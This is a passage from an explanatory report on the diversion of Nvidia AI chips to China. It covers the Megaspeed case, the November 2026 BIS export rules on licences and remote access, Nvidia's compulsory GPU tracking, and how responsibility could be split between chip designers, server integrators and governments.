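Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed because of the refusal, though it isn't clear that an export rule required it to. By then Megaspeed had already bought much of its hardware, and ending sales didn't establish what was in the boxes. It also isn't clear how quickly the government found out. Senator Mike Rounds asked when Nvidia had told the Commerce Department, and Huang said he didn't know the details.

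### The general counsel's account

Teter spoke to House committee leaders behind closed doors on December 2, so his testimony is known mainly from what lawmakers told reporters. Representative Brian Mast said Teter had "in many cases" given detailed accounts of Nvidia's customers and their ties to the Chinese government, and had contradicted Huang "in a number of places", according to The Standard's *Nvidia's top lawyer contradicts CEO Huang in interview, US lawmakers say* (2026). If Mast is right, Nvidia's lawyers knew more about the company's indirect customers than Huang suggested when he told Congress that it knew little about anyone beyond its direct ones. But Representative John Moolenaar said Teter had failed to give clear answers on export compliance.

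Representative Gregory Meeks concluded that Nvidia "had no real person in charge" of complying with export controls. Daily Sabah's *Nvidia lawyer says alleged Chinese spy sought job at chipmaker* reports that Huang had named Teter, but Teter had said it wasn't really him. Having no one in charge would be a serious weakness in any inspection program, because someone has to decide what to do after a failed visit, though Teter apparently did decide in Megaspeed's case.

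The inspections also had a possible conflict of interest. Jensen Huang has admitted to a relationship with Alice Huang. According to Mast, Teter said he didn't know about it when he intervened in an investigation of Megaspeed. Nvidia stopped the sales more than a year before the relationship became public.

### The blacklisting

Nvidia's no-sell list didn't by itself bind integrators or resellers. The records Reuters reviewed show Megaspeed's Indonesian unit importing Nvidia hardware between 2024 and 2026, so some of it may have arrived after Nvidia's decision. Any hardware that did could have come from old orders or been secondhand.

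On November 23, 2026, BIS put Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand on the Entity List, its main trade blacklist. Anyone sending them goods covered by US export rules now needs a license, and BIS will deny applications by default. The step came 17 months after Nvidia's own decision. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had publicly complained about the delay and had also asked whether Nvidia knew its client, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026).

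Eastland and Diaz's *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe* quotes a filing in which BIS cited a "significant risk" of the companies "being or becoming involved" in diversion. This risk finding doesn't establish that any of them diverted a chip. One of the seven, Apex Enterprise Solutions, belongs to Alibaba, which called that listing erroneous. The Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation of Megaspeed but hasn't charged it, and Singapore is also investigating. Megaspeed has hired outside lawyers to conduct an internal inquiry, according to The Free Press Journal's *US Blacklists Megaspeed, Six Affiliates As Jensen Huang Returns As Nvidia CEO*.

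Chris McGuire, the former National Security Council official, argued that the listing would barely affect Megaspeed's access to Nvidia chips. BIS had left out Footnote 4, a designation that extends a listing to more foreign-made goods, and TSMC makes most of the chips in Taiwan. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* replied that a separate rule already covers advanced AI chips wherever they are made. That seems right for the most powerful chips, but leaving out Footnote 4 could still matter for weaker ones.

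### Resale and leasing chains

Megaspeed and the unnamed Malaysian customer were both outside the United States. CBS News and C4ADS, a Washington nonprofit that uses public data to uncover smuggling and sanctions violations, looked at American buyers. They searched corporate filings, court records and ownership data for the companies behind Nvidia's listed partners. CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* names two partners with Chinese owners, RiCloud AI and Aivres.

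RiCloud AI, a data center company in San Jose, belongs to a group based in Shenzhen. It became an Nvidia partner within ten weeks of incorporating and later became a "preferred" partner, with priority access to chips. In 2026 it agreed to lease 300 servers with B300 chips to Agencia Comercial Spirits, a Taiwanese whisky importer, for $120 million. Agencia's net income in 2025 was $609,000. The US government hasn't accused RiCloud or its parent of wrongdoing.

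The deal resembles an example in BIS's guidance, in which a small bakery orders lasers. Agencia had announced a move into data centers that February, which would explain the deal, but a supplier could check this by asking where Agencia had the roughly 5 MW needed to run 300 servers at 17 kW each. A lease also means that the company that owns the servers may not be the one that holds or uses them. Nvidia's accounts classify its sales to RiCloud as American, and a register of owners would list RiCloud, even if Agencia held the servers and rented them to somebody else.

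The server integrator Aivres changed its name from Inspur after the 2023 blacklisting of companies in the Chinese group. CBS News calls Inspur its parent, though the Wall Street Journal had described a smaller, indirect stake. Between April 2024 and February 2026, Aivres exported at least $5.6 billion of advanced technology to Southeast Asia, including some $3 billion of computers with Blackwell chips, according to the New York Times analysis. The chips went to Megaspeed and Aolani, which provided cloud services to Alibaba and ByteDance. These exports aren't evidence of smuggling, because renting chips outside China to Chinese customers was generally legal during that period.

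CBS also looked into who supplied the servers in the case against Greg Lui, who has pleaded not guilty. According to his indictment, his company bought 100 H100 servers for more than $22 million from an unnamed manufacturer. Records link Lui to 2CRSi, a French-owned server integrator that listed his firm as an authorized partner. 2CRSi, which isn't accused of wrongdoing, says it received a grand jury subpoena about a customer it had reported to the authorities. 2CRSi didn't confirm in its statement that the customer was Lui, but if it was, an integrator noticed something that led it to report him.

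C4ADS (2026) combined Chinese government records with corporate and Southeast Asian trade data, and found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026. The chips, enough to fill seven ordinary servers, cost $1.7 million, or about $30,000 each. They came bundled into much larger contracts through companies without credentials. The count is a minimum for this kind of buyer, because government records reveal only purchases recorded in enough detail to recognize, and it is little guide to the total across all buyers. C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) recommends that chip producers verify that their products reach only authorized buyers, and that governments set stronger checks for intermediaries.

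## November and December 2026: new licences, required tracking and the dispute over responsibility

Gigabyte shipped its rack to Malaysia in late 2025, when US rules generally let companies send AI servers there without a license. BIS ended that on November 19, 2026, eight days before Bloomberg reported that the rack was in Shanghai. Its new rule requires licenses for advanced chips and servers going to five countries, including Malaysia, and restricts renting computing power to Chinese companies from data centers outside the United States. The rule took effect at once because it is an interim final rule, but the public can comment until January 19, 2027. It also formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule, which the administration had declined to enforce since May 2025.

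According to BIS's *News and Updates*, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed the work and wrote the text. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) treats this as a sign of disagreement within the government over whether to issue the rule. BIS still has to decide the license applications and investigate violations.

### Who has to apply and who has to report

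The five countries are Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. Companies now need a license to send the hardware to any of them or transfer it within them, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The rule on transfers within a country matters most for custody. A Malaysian distributor could previously resell servers to another Malaysian company without telling any government. It now generally needs a license, so an honest resale leaves a record at BIS.

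BIS will judge applications case by case. It will consider how well the destination country enforces export controls and whether it cooperates with BIS, so a Malaysian buyer's chances depend partly on its own government.

Exporters don't need a license if the company receiving or using the hardware, or its ultimate parent, is headquartered in the United States. An American cloud company can therefore keep equipping a data center in Johor. In exchange, the exporter must report each month's sales to BIS by the first business day of the next month, so the first reports would have been due on December 1. Each report must include the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, any additional end users, the product, its processing performance, the quantity and the date, but not serial numbers. BIS has published filing instructions and warns that they may change.

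The new exemption doesn't cancel the 2023 requirement that companies with a Chinese parent get a license wherever the hardware is going. That requirement covers a company such as RiCloud AI, which has a parent in Shenzhen, even though its San Jose office might seem to meet the headquarters test.

| Event | Company responsible | What it needs or files |
|---|---|---|
| Servers go to a non-US company in one of the five countries | The company shipping them, often the integrator | A license |
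| Servers go to a US-headquartered company there | The company shipping them | A monthly report |
| A distributor resells servers within one of the five countries | The distributor | A license, or a monthly report if the buyer is American |
| Chips go to a foreign data center known to rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies | The company shipping them | A license |
| A foreign data center starts renting out chips this way after delivery | The owner, operator or whoever transfers the chips | A license |
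| A foreign data center was already doing so before the rule | The operator | A license by February 17, 2027 |

In the invented order of 128 chips, the designer still makes a domestic sale and files nothing. The integrator needs a licence to ship its 16 servers to the distributor in Singapore. The distributor needs authorization to pass ten servers to the operator and six to the smaller reseller, although the integrator might be able to name all these companies in one application. If the six servers then turned up in China, BIS could find the reseller's name in its own files, but it would need the integrator's build record to connect a photographed board number to one of the six.

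A dishonest distributor can skip the application, just as the buyers in earlier cases allegedly lied about the end user. But prosecutors would no longer have to show that the servers reached China, because the unlicensed resale would itself be a violation.

If the rule had applied at the time, Super Micro's sales to OBON in Thailand and Aivres's sale to Indosat would have needed licenses. Flying Tiger's purchase wouldn't have needed one under this part of the rule, because neither Taiwan nor Japan is on the list. The Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting other officials, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). Shipments already in transit when BIS published the rule could continue under the old terms if they arrived within 30 days.

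BIS also tightened its foundry rule of January 2025. Previously, a foundry could clear some chips by showing that they had few enough transistors, regardless of who designed them. If the designer or its parent is in China, another country of concern or one of the five newly controlled countries, that is generally no longer enough, and BIS must have approved or authorized the designer. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) predicts immediate disruption for designers in Israel, which need full approval because they can't use the lighter authorization procedure. Foundries still don't have to track a chip past their own customer.

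### The data center's own customers

The provisions on remote access apply to data centers anywhere outside the United States. A supplier needs a license if it knows its chips are going to a data center that provides, or will provide, more than 12 million units of total processing performance to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. "Knowledge" again includes awareness of a high probability.

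Total processing performance is the same measure BIS uses to decide which chips to control, added up over all the chips involved. An H100 scores 15,832, so the limit works out as follows:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 H100s, or 95 servers with eight each

The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) does the same for newer hardware. Three GB300 racks total about 11.7 million, just below the limit, and a fourth exceeds it. At the earlier estimate of 17 kW per server, 95 servers need about 1.6 MW, so the rule covers much smaller operations than the 10 MW data centers that BIS told exporters in May 2025 to watch. Indosat's 32 racks total about 83 million, nearly seven times the limit.

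An operator can't avoid the limit by splitting a customer's capacity among several buildings, because BIS adds up the capacity of data centers that share workloads over a network. The rule also covers renting to a middleman outside China that trains or supplies models for a Chinese company.

The biggest change for sellers is that a supplier to a foreign data center is now expected to obtain information about the data center's own know-your-customer checks and be able to show it to BIS. BIS's older guidance let a seller that saw no red flags take the buyer's word. The checks must cover whether people or companies in China directly or indirectly own or control any of the data center's customers. If the data center can't or won't answer, BIS presumes that the supplier knows about the restricted use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping.

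This removes much of the legal advantage of not asking. The information still comes from the operator, which wants to keep its customers and get its chips. An integrator can check whether a named customer exists and who owns it, but has no practical way to find a customer the operator leaves out.

The duties also continue after delivery. A supplier that ships without a license has to warn the recipient that a later switch to restricted rentals would require one. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) specifies that whoever uses or transfers the hardware for that purpose must get the license. A data center in Johor that bought its servers for Malaysian banks would therefore have to apply before renting enough of them to a company in Shenzhen. The integrator would have met its duty by giving the warning, unless it was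 still supplying the data center and learned of the change.

Operators that were already renting a "significant volume" of computing power to these companies have 90 days from the effective date to get a license. Those without one after that face restrictions on future purchases, a weak threat to an operator that already has the hardware it needs. A&O Shearman notes that the rule leaves "significant volume" undefined in this passage, though the 12 million limit is a reasonable guess.

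The rule has two notable gaps. It doesn't cover data centers inside the United States, because their chips haven't been exported, so a Chinese company could apparently still rent from one without triggering the rule. BIS also exempts computing power used exclusively for commercial recommender systems, the software that ranks products or videos for users, if the supplier files certain information. Systems that generate text, images or software don't qualify. Only the operator can see whether a customer has switched from ranking videos to training a language model on the same machines, and it may not look closely.

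### BIS's reading of its 2023 rule

BIS has also said that some of these rentals were already illegal. Its October 2023 revision required a license for hardware exported "for an entity" with headquarters or a parent in China. Many companies took this to mean that the Chinese company had to buy or receive the hardware. In the preamble to the new rule, BIS says the requirement "is not, and has never been" so narrow. On its reading, an export was also "for" a Chinese company that was the data center's exclusive or main remote user, meaning it used more than half of the computing power. Holland & Knight quotes BIS as advising companies that violated this requirement to disclose the violations voluntarily.

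BIS's earlier advice seems hard to reconcile with this. WilmerHale quotes BIS guidance that providing computing capacity "would not be subject to the EAR" (BIS's export regulations) because the provider doesn't send the user any hardware, software or technology. BIS can answer that the guidance was about the rental, while the 2023 rule was about exporting the chips used for it. That distinction is logical, but it would have helped companies more if BIS had made it in 2023.

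On BIS's reading, the Indosat sale, which lawyers had called legal, would have needed an export license if the GPUs meant for the Shanghai startup made up more than half of the data center's computing power. Aivres had introduced the startup to Indosat, so it would have had trouble arguing that it didn't know who the user was. A seller that had not involved itself in its customer's business would have a better defense for its older sales.

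A court might disagree with BIS about its authority. The agency had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend its powers to remote access, apparently because it thought it needed new legislation. WilmerHale argues that the new rule seems to claim authority over a service as well as goods. The licences for the five countries look safer from challenge because they concern the movement of hardware, which BIS has long regulated.

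### Nvidia makes tracking compulsory

Nvidia announced in late 2026 that it will require customers to use Fleet Intelligence, the software that reports where GPUs are running. The requirement will apply first to partners in Southeast Asia and then to all neoclouds outside the United States. Nvidia also promised checks on hardware after shipment, a chief compliance officer and a board committee to oversee compliance.

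If every GPU in an order has to check in, Nvidia can compare the GPUs that check in with the ones it sold. For servers bought through an integrator, it also needs the integrator's list of which GPUs went to which buyer. Even an honest buyer will have some GPUs in boxes or awaiting repair, so the comparison works best if buyers have a deadline for switching on each delivery and a way to report delays.

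The software would probably have been more useful against Megaspeed than against OBON. Megaspeed ran data centers, and a shortfall of tens of thousands of GPUs would have stood out on a complete list. OBON's servers were allegedly in storage or already in China when auditors came, and such a buyer would have said it hadn't installed them yet. Post-shipment checks are meant for such cases. An inspector who arrives with a list of GPUs that have never checked in can ask to see those machines instead of choosing boxes at random.

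Nvidia hasn't disclosed the penalty for a customer that doesn't enroll or stops reporting. It could refuse to supply more chips, remove the customer from its approved list or withdraw support.

Nvidia also hasn't disclosed who will receive the data. If only Nvidia sees it, the company that sold the chips will decide whether a missing GPU is worth reporting. If BIS receives it too, foreign customers will send the US government an inventory of their AI hardware. Integrators would benefit from seeing the data because they have the customer contracts and can stop the next delivery, but they could also learn about their rivals' customers from it.

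Whatever the arrangement, Nvidia will find it harder to say that it doesn't know where its chips are. If the software shows a GPU in China that nobody had a licence to send there, General Prohibition Ten bars Nvidia from servicing it, and Nvidia may have to explain further sales to the same buyer.

Much also depends on which neoclouds Nvidia counts as non-US. If it goes by headquarters address, a Californian company with a foreign parent would escape the requirement. BIS asks for the ultimate parent in its monthly reports, and that seems the better test.

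The new compliance officer might address the complaint that nobody at Nvidia was really in charge of export controls, but the title alone won't be enough. At Super Micro, executives allegedly got the compliance team's holds lifted. Nvidia's officer will need the power to stop a sale and keep it stopped, with appeals going to the board committee when senior managers disagree. Jensen Huang's return as chief executive soon after he resigned in November may test the committee's own independence. In Hendrix's transcript of the December 3 Senate hearing, Senator Elizabeth Warren says he got the job back after President Trump intervened with the board.

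Companies further down the chain have also reacted. Nvidia's manufacturing partners reportedly halted shipments, which prevents new diversion while the halt lasts but doesn't help locate machines already delivered. After the trace, Gigabyte promised ownership checks close to what BIS now expects anyway, but BIS also wants the checks to cover the data center's customers.

### Malaysia asks for a list

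Malaysia's government has asked for a list of the companies importing the chips. Much of the hardware is supposed to be in Malaysia, but the government apparently can't produce such a list itself.

Malaysia's customs service handles the imports, but a customs file on a server may not show that it contains AI chips, let alone which ones. The named importer may be a freight company or a distributor. Resales within Malaysia create no customs record. When Singapore asked Malaysia in early 2025 where the servers in its fraud case had gone, Malaysian officials would have had to work from files like these.

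Malaysia is also starting to collect its own information. Its trade minister said in November that data centers would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Inspectors can check one figure against the other. At 17 kW per server, a data center that reports importing 1,000 servers should eventually draw about 17 MW. If it draws 5 MW a year later, about 700 servers are switched off, somewhere else or barely working. An inspector would know which building to visit, but would still have to find out which explanation is right. The operator can't easily inflate the power figure, because the electricity company can confirm it.

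Malaysia also has powers that BIS and Nvidia lack. It can require a company on its territory to allow inspections, produce its accounts and explain a missing server, and it can punish false answers in its courts. It has had less reason to use these powers, because the data centers bring investment and the rules being broken are mainly American. BIS has now given it more reason, since license decisions will depend partly on how well Malaysia enforces its controls. The Vanguard USA also reports that Commerce could use import restrictions or blacklistings against countries that tolerate evasion.

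### "Our customers' customers' customer"

At the Senate hearing, Huang said that diversion happens at "our customers' customers' customer" and that no company can stop it alone. The senators replied that Nvidia had claimed to be tracking its chips, and Warren pointed to Huang's claim to have counted Megaspeed's chips. If Nvidia could count the chips to show that none were missing, it is hard to see why it couldn't also have noticed missing chips.

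Huang's phrase fits Flying Tiger exactly. Nvidia supplied Super Micro, which sold to Albatron, which sold to Flying Tiger. But Nvidia had approved Flying Tiger itself, so being three sales away didn't prevent Nvidia from learning who the buyer was or refusing the sale.

Huang's claim that no company can do it alone is better supported. Nvidia can't tell from its own files which GPUs an integrator put into a server, and it can't search a warehouse in Bangkok. Committee chairman Tim Scott named smuggling, intermediaries in other countries and remote access as separate ways around the controls, and a different company has the best evidence of each. But Scott also asked whether companies could be trusted with such technology "without perpetual oversight". Warren also blamed the government, arguing that Commerce had the tools to stop the chips and didn't use them. She cited reports that the department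 had muzzled investigators looking into Megaspeed.

The three main candidates for primary responsibility are the chip designer, the server integrator and a government that keeps a register. They differ in what they know, what they can do about a dishonest buyer and what they have to gain by investigating.

| | Information | Leverage | Incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip designer | The identity of every GPU, and the location of those that report | Can withhold chips from any integrator or buyer | Loses sales by refusing buyers, but each buyer is usually a small share |
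| Server integrator | The contents of each server and the name of the next buyer | Can end sales and support | May lose a large customer to a rival |
| Government register | Whatever sellers and owners report | Can deny licenses, blacklist and prosecute | Earns nothing from the sale, but has other trade goals and limited staff |

The case for holding the designer responsible rests mainly on its leverage. Dozens of companies can build a server, but all of them need Nvidia's chips, and a buyer that one integrator turns away can try another. Only Nvidia can make every integrator apply the same rule to its chips. It can also see orders that are split among integrators. If a buyer ordered three GB300 racks from each of four companies, each company would know only of an order just under BIS's new limit, but the total would be almost four times the limit.

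Nvidia also has less to lose than an integrator does from turning away a suspicious buyer. OBON was a major customer for Super Micro but accounted for very little of Nvidia's revenue. However, Nvidia has many such buyers, and a policy strict enough to catch most of them would also lose it legitimate sales. Its sales staff have the same reasons to approve a large order as those at other companies. Making the designer responsible would therefore work better with outside inspectors who had to report what they found.

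An integrator is the natural choice to answer for the facts that only it has, and it is often the exporter that BIS holds responsible. It can also withhold the second half of an order until someone has confirmed that the first half is running. But an integrator that insists on this could lose business to one that doesn't, unless Nvidia or BIS imposes the same requirement on both. An integrator may also know nothing about where the servers go after its buyer, as was the case with Gigabyte.

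A government register would solve the problem of rivals undercutting one another, and it could cover AMD's chips as well as Nvidia's. BIS now has part of one, because license applications and monthly reports will cover lawful sales into the five countries. Sellers already have the chips' serial numbers, so adding them to the reports would be a small change. BIS could then match a chip found in China to a declared owner.

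The register is useful only if somebody acts on it. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed long before BIS blacklisted the company, despite its commercial interest in continuing. The register would also have little value without inspections, which BIS can't carry out in Malaysia without Malaysia's help.

The duties would be better divided among integrators, designers and governments than assigned to any one of them. Integrators could report the contents and buyer of each server, designers could check that the GPUs come online where they should, and governments could keep the list and send inspectors when they don't. Nvidia would then be answerable for ignoring a GPU that never checked in, but not for every lie told by a reseller in Bangkok. Companies could also no longer excuse a missing chip by pointing to the next company's records, since the list would show which company had to account for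 it.

### What Congress has left to decide

Nvidia can withdraw or soften its requirements at any time, and BIS can do the same with its rule. Members of Congress want to put some of the controls into law, but none of the main bills had become law by the December 3 hearing.

The Chip Security Act, which would require location checks and reports of diversion, had advanced to a full House vote in March. Nvidia's compulsory software covers part of the location requirement for newer chips, but customers accept it by contract and Nvidia sets the terms. The duty to report would add more, because a company that noticed a missing server would have to tell BIS even if it wanted to keep the customer.

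The AI Overwatch Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in January 2026, would let Congress review and block licenses to sell advanced chips to China, much as it can with foreign arms sales. It covers sales the government knows about and has agreed to, so it would do little to show where diverted chips had gone.

Lawmakers could also add chip controls to the defense bill that Congress passes every year. Warren told the hearing that Huang had successfully lobbied to keep chip provisions out of the previous year's bill, and that supporters were trying again. On December 3, lawmakers were still considering stricter chip controls for the new bill but wanted President Trump's approval first, according to The Washington Sun. They have little time, because any bill that hasn't passed when the new Congress convenes in January 2027 lapses and has to be reintroduced.
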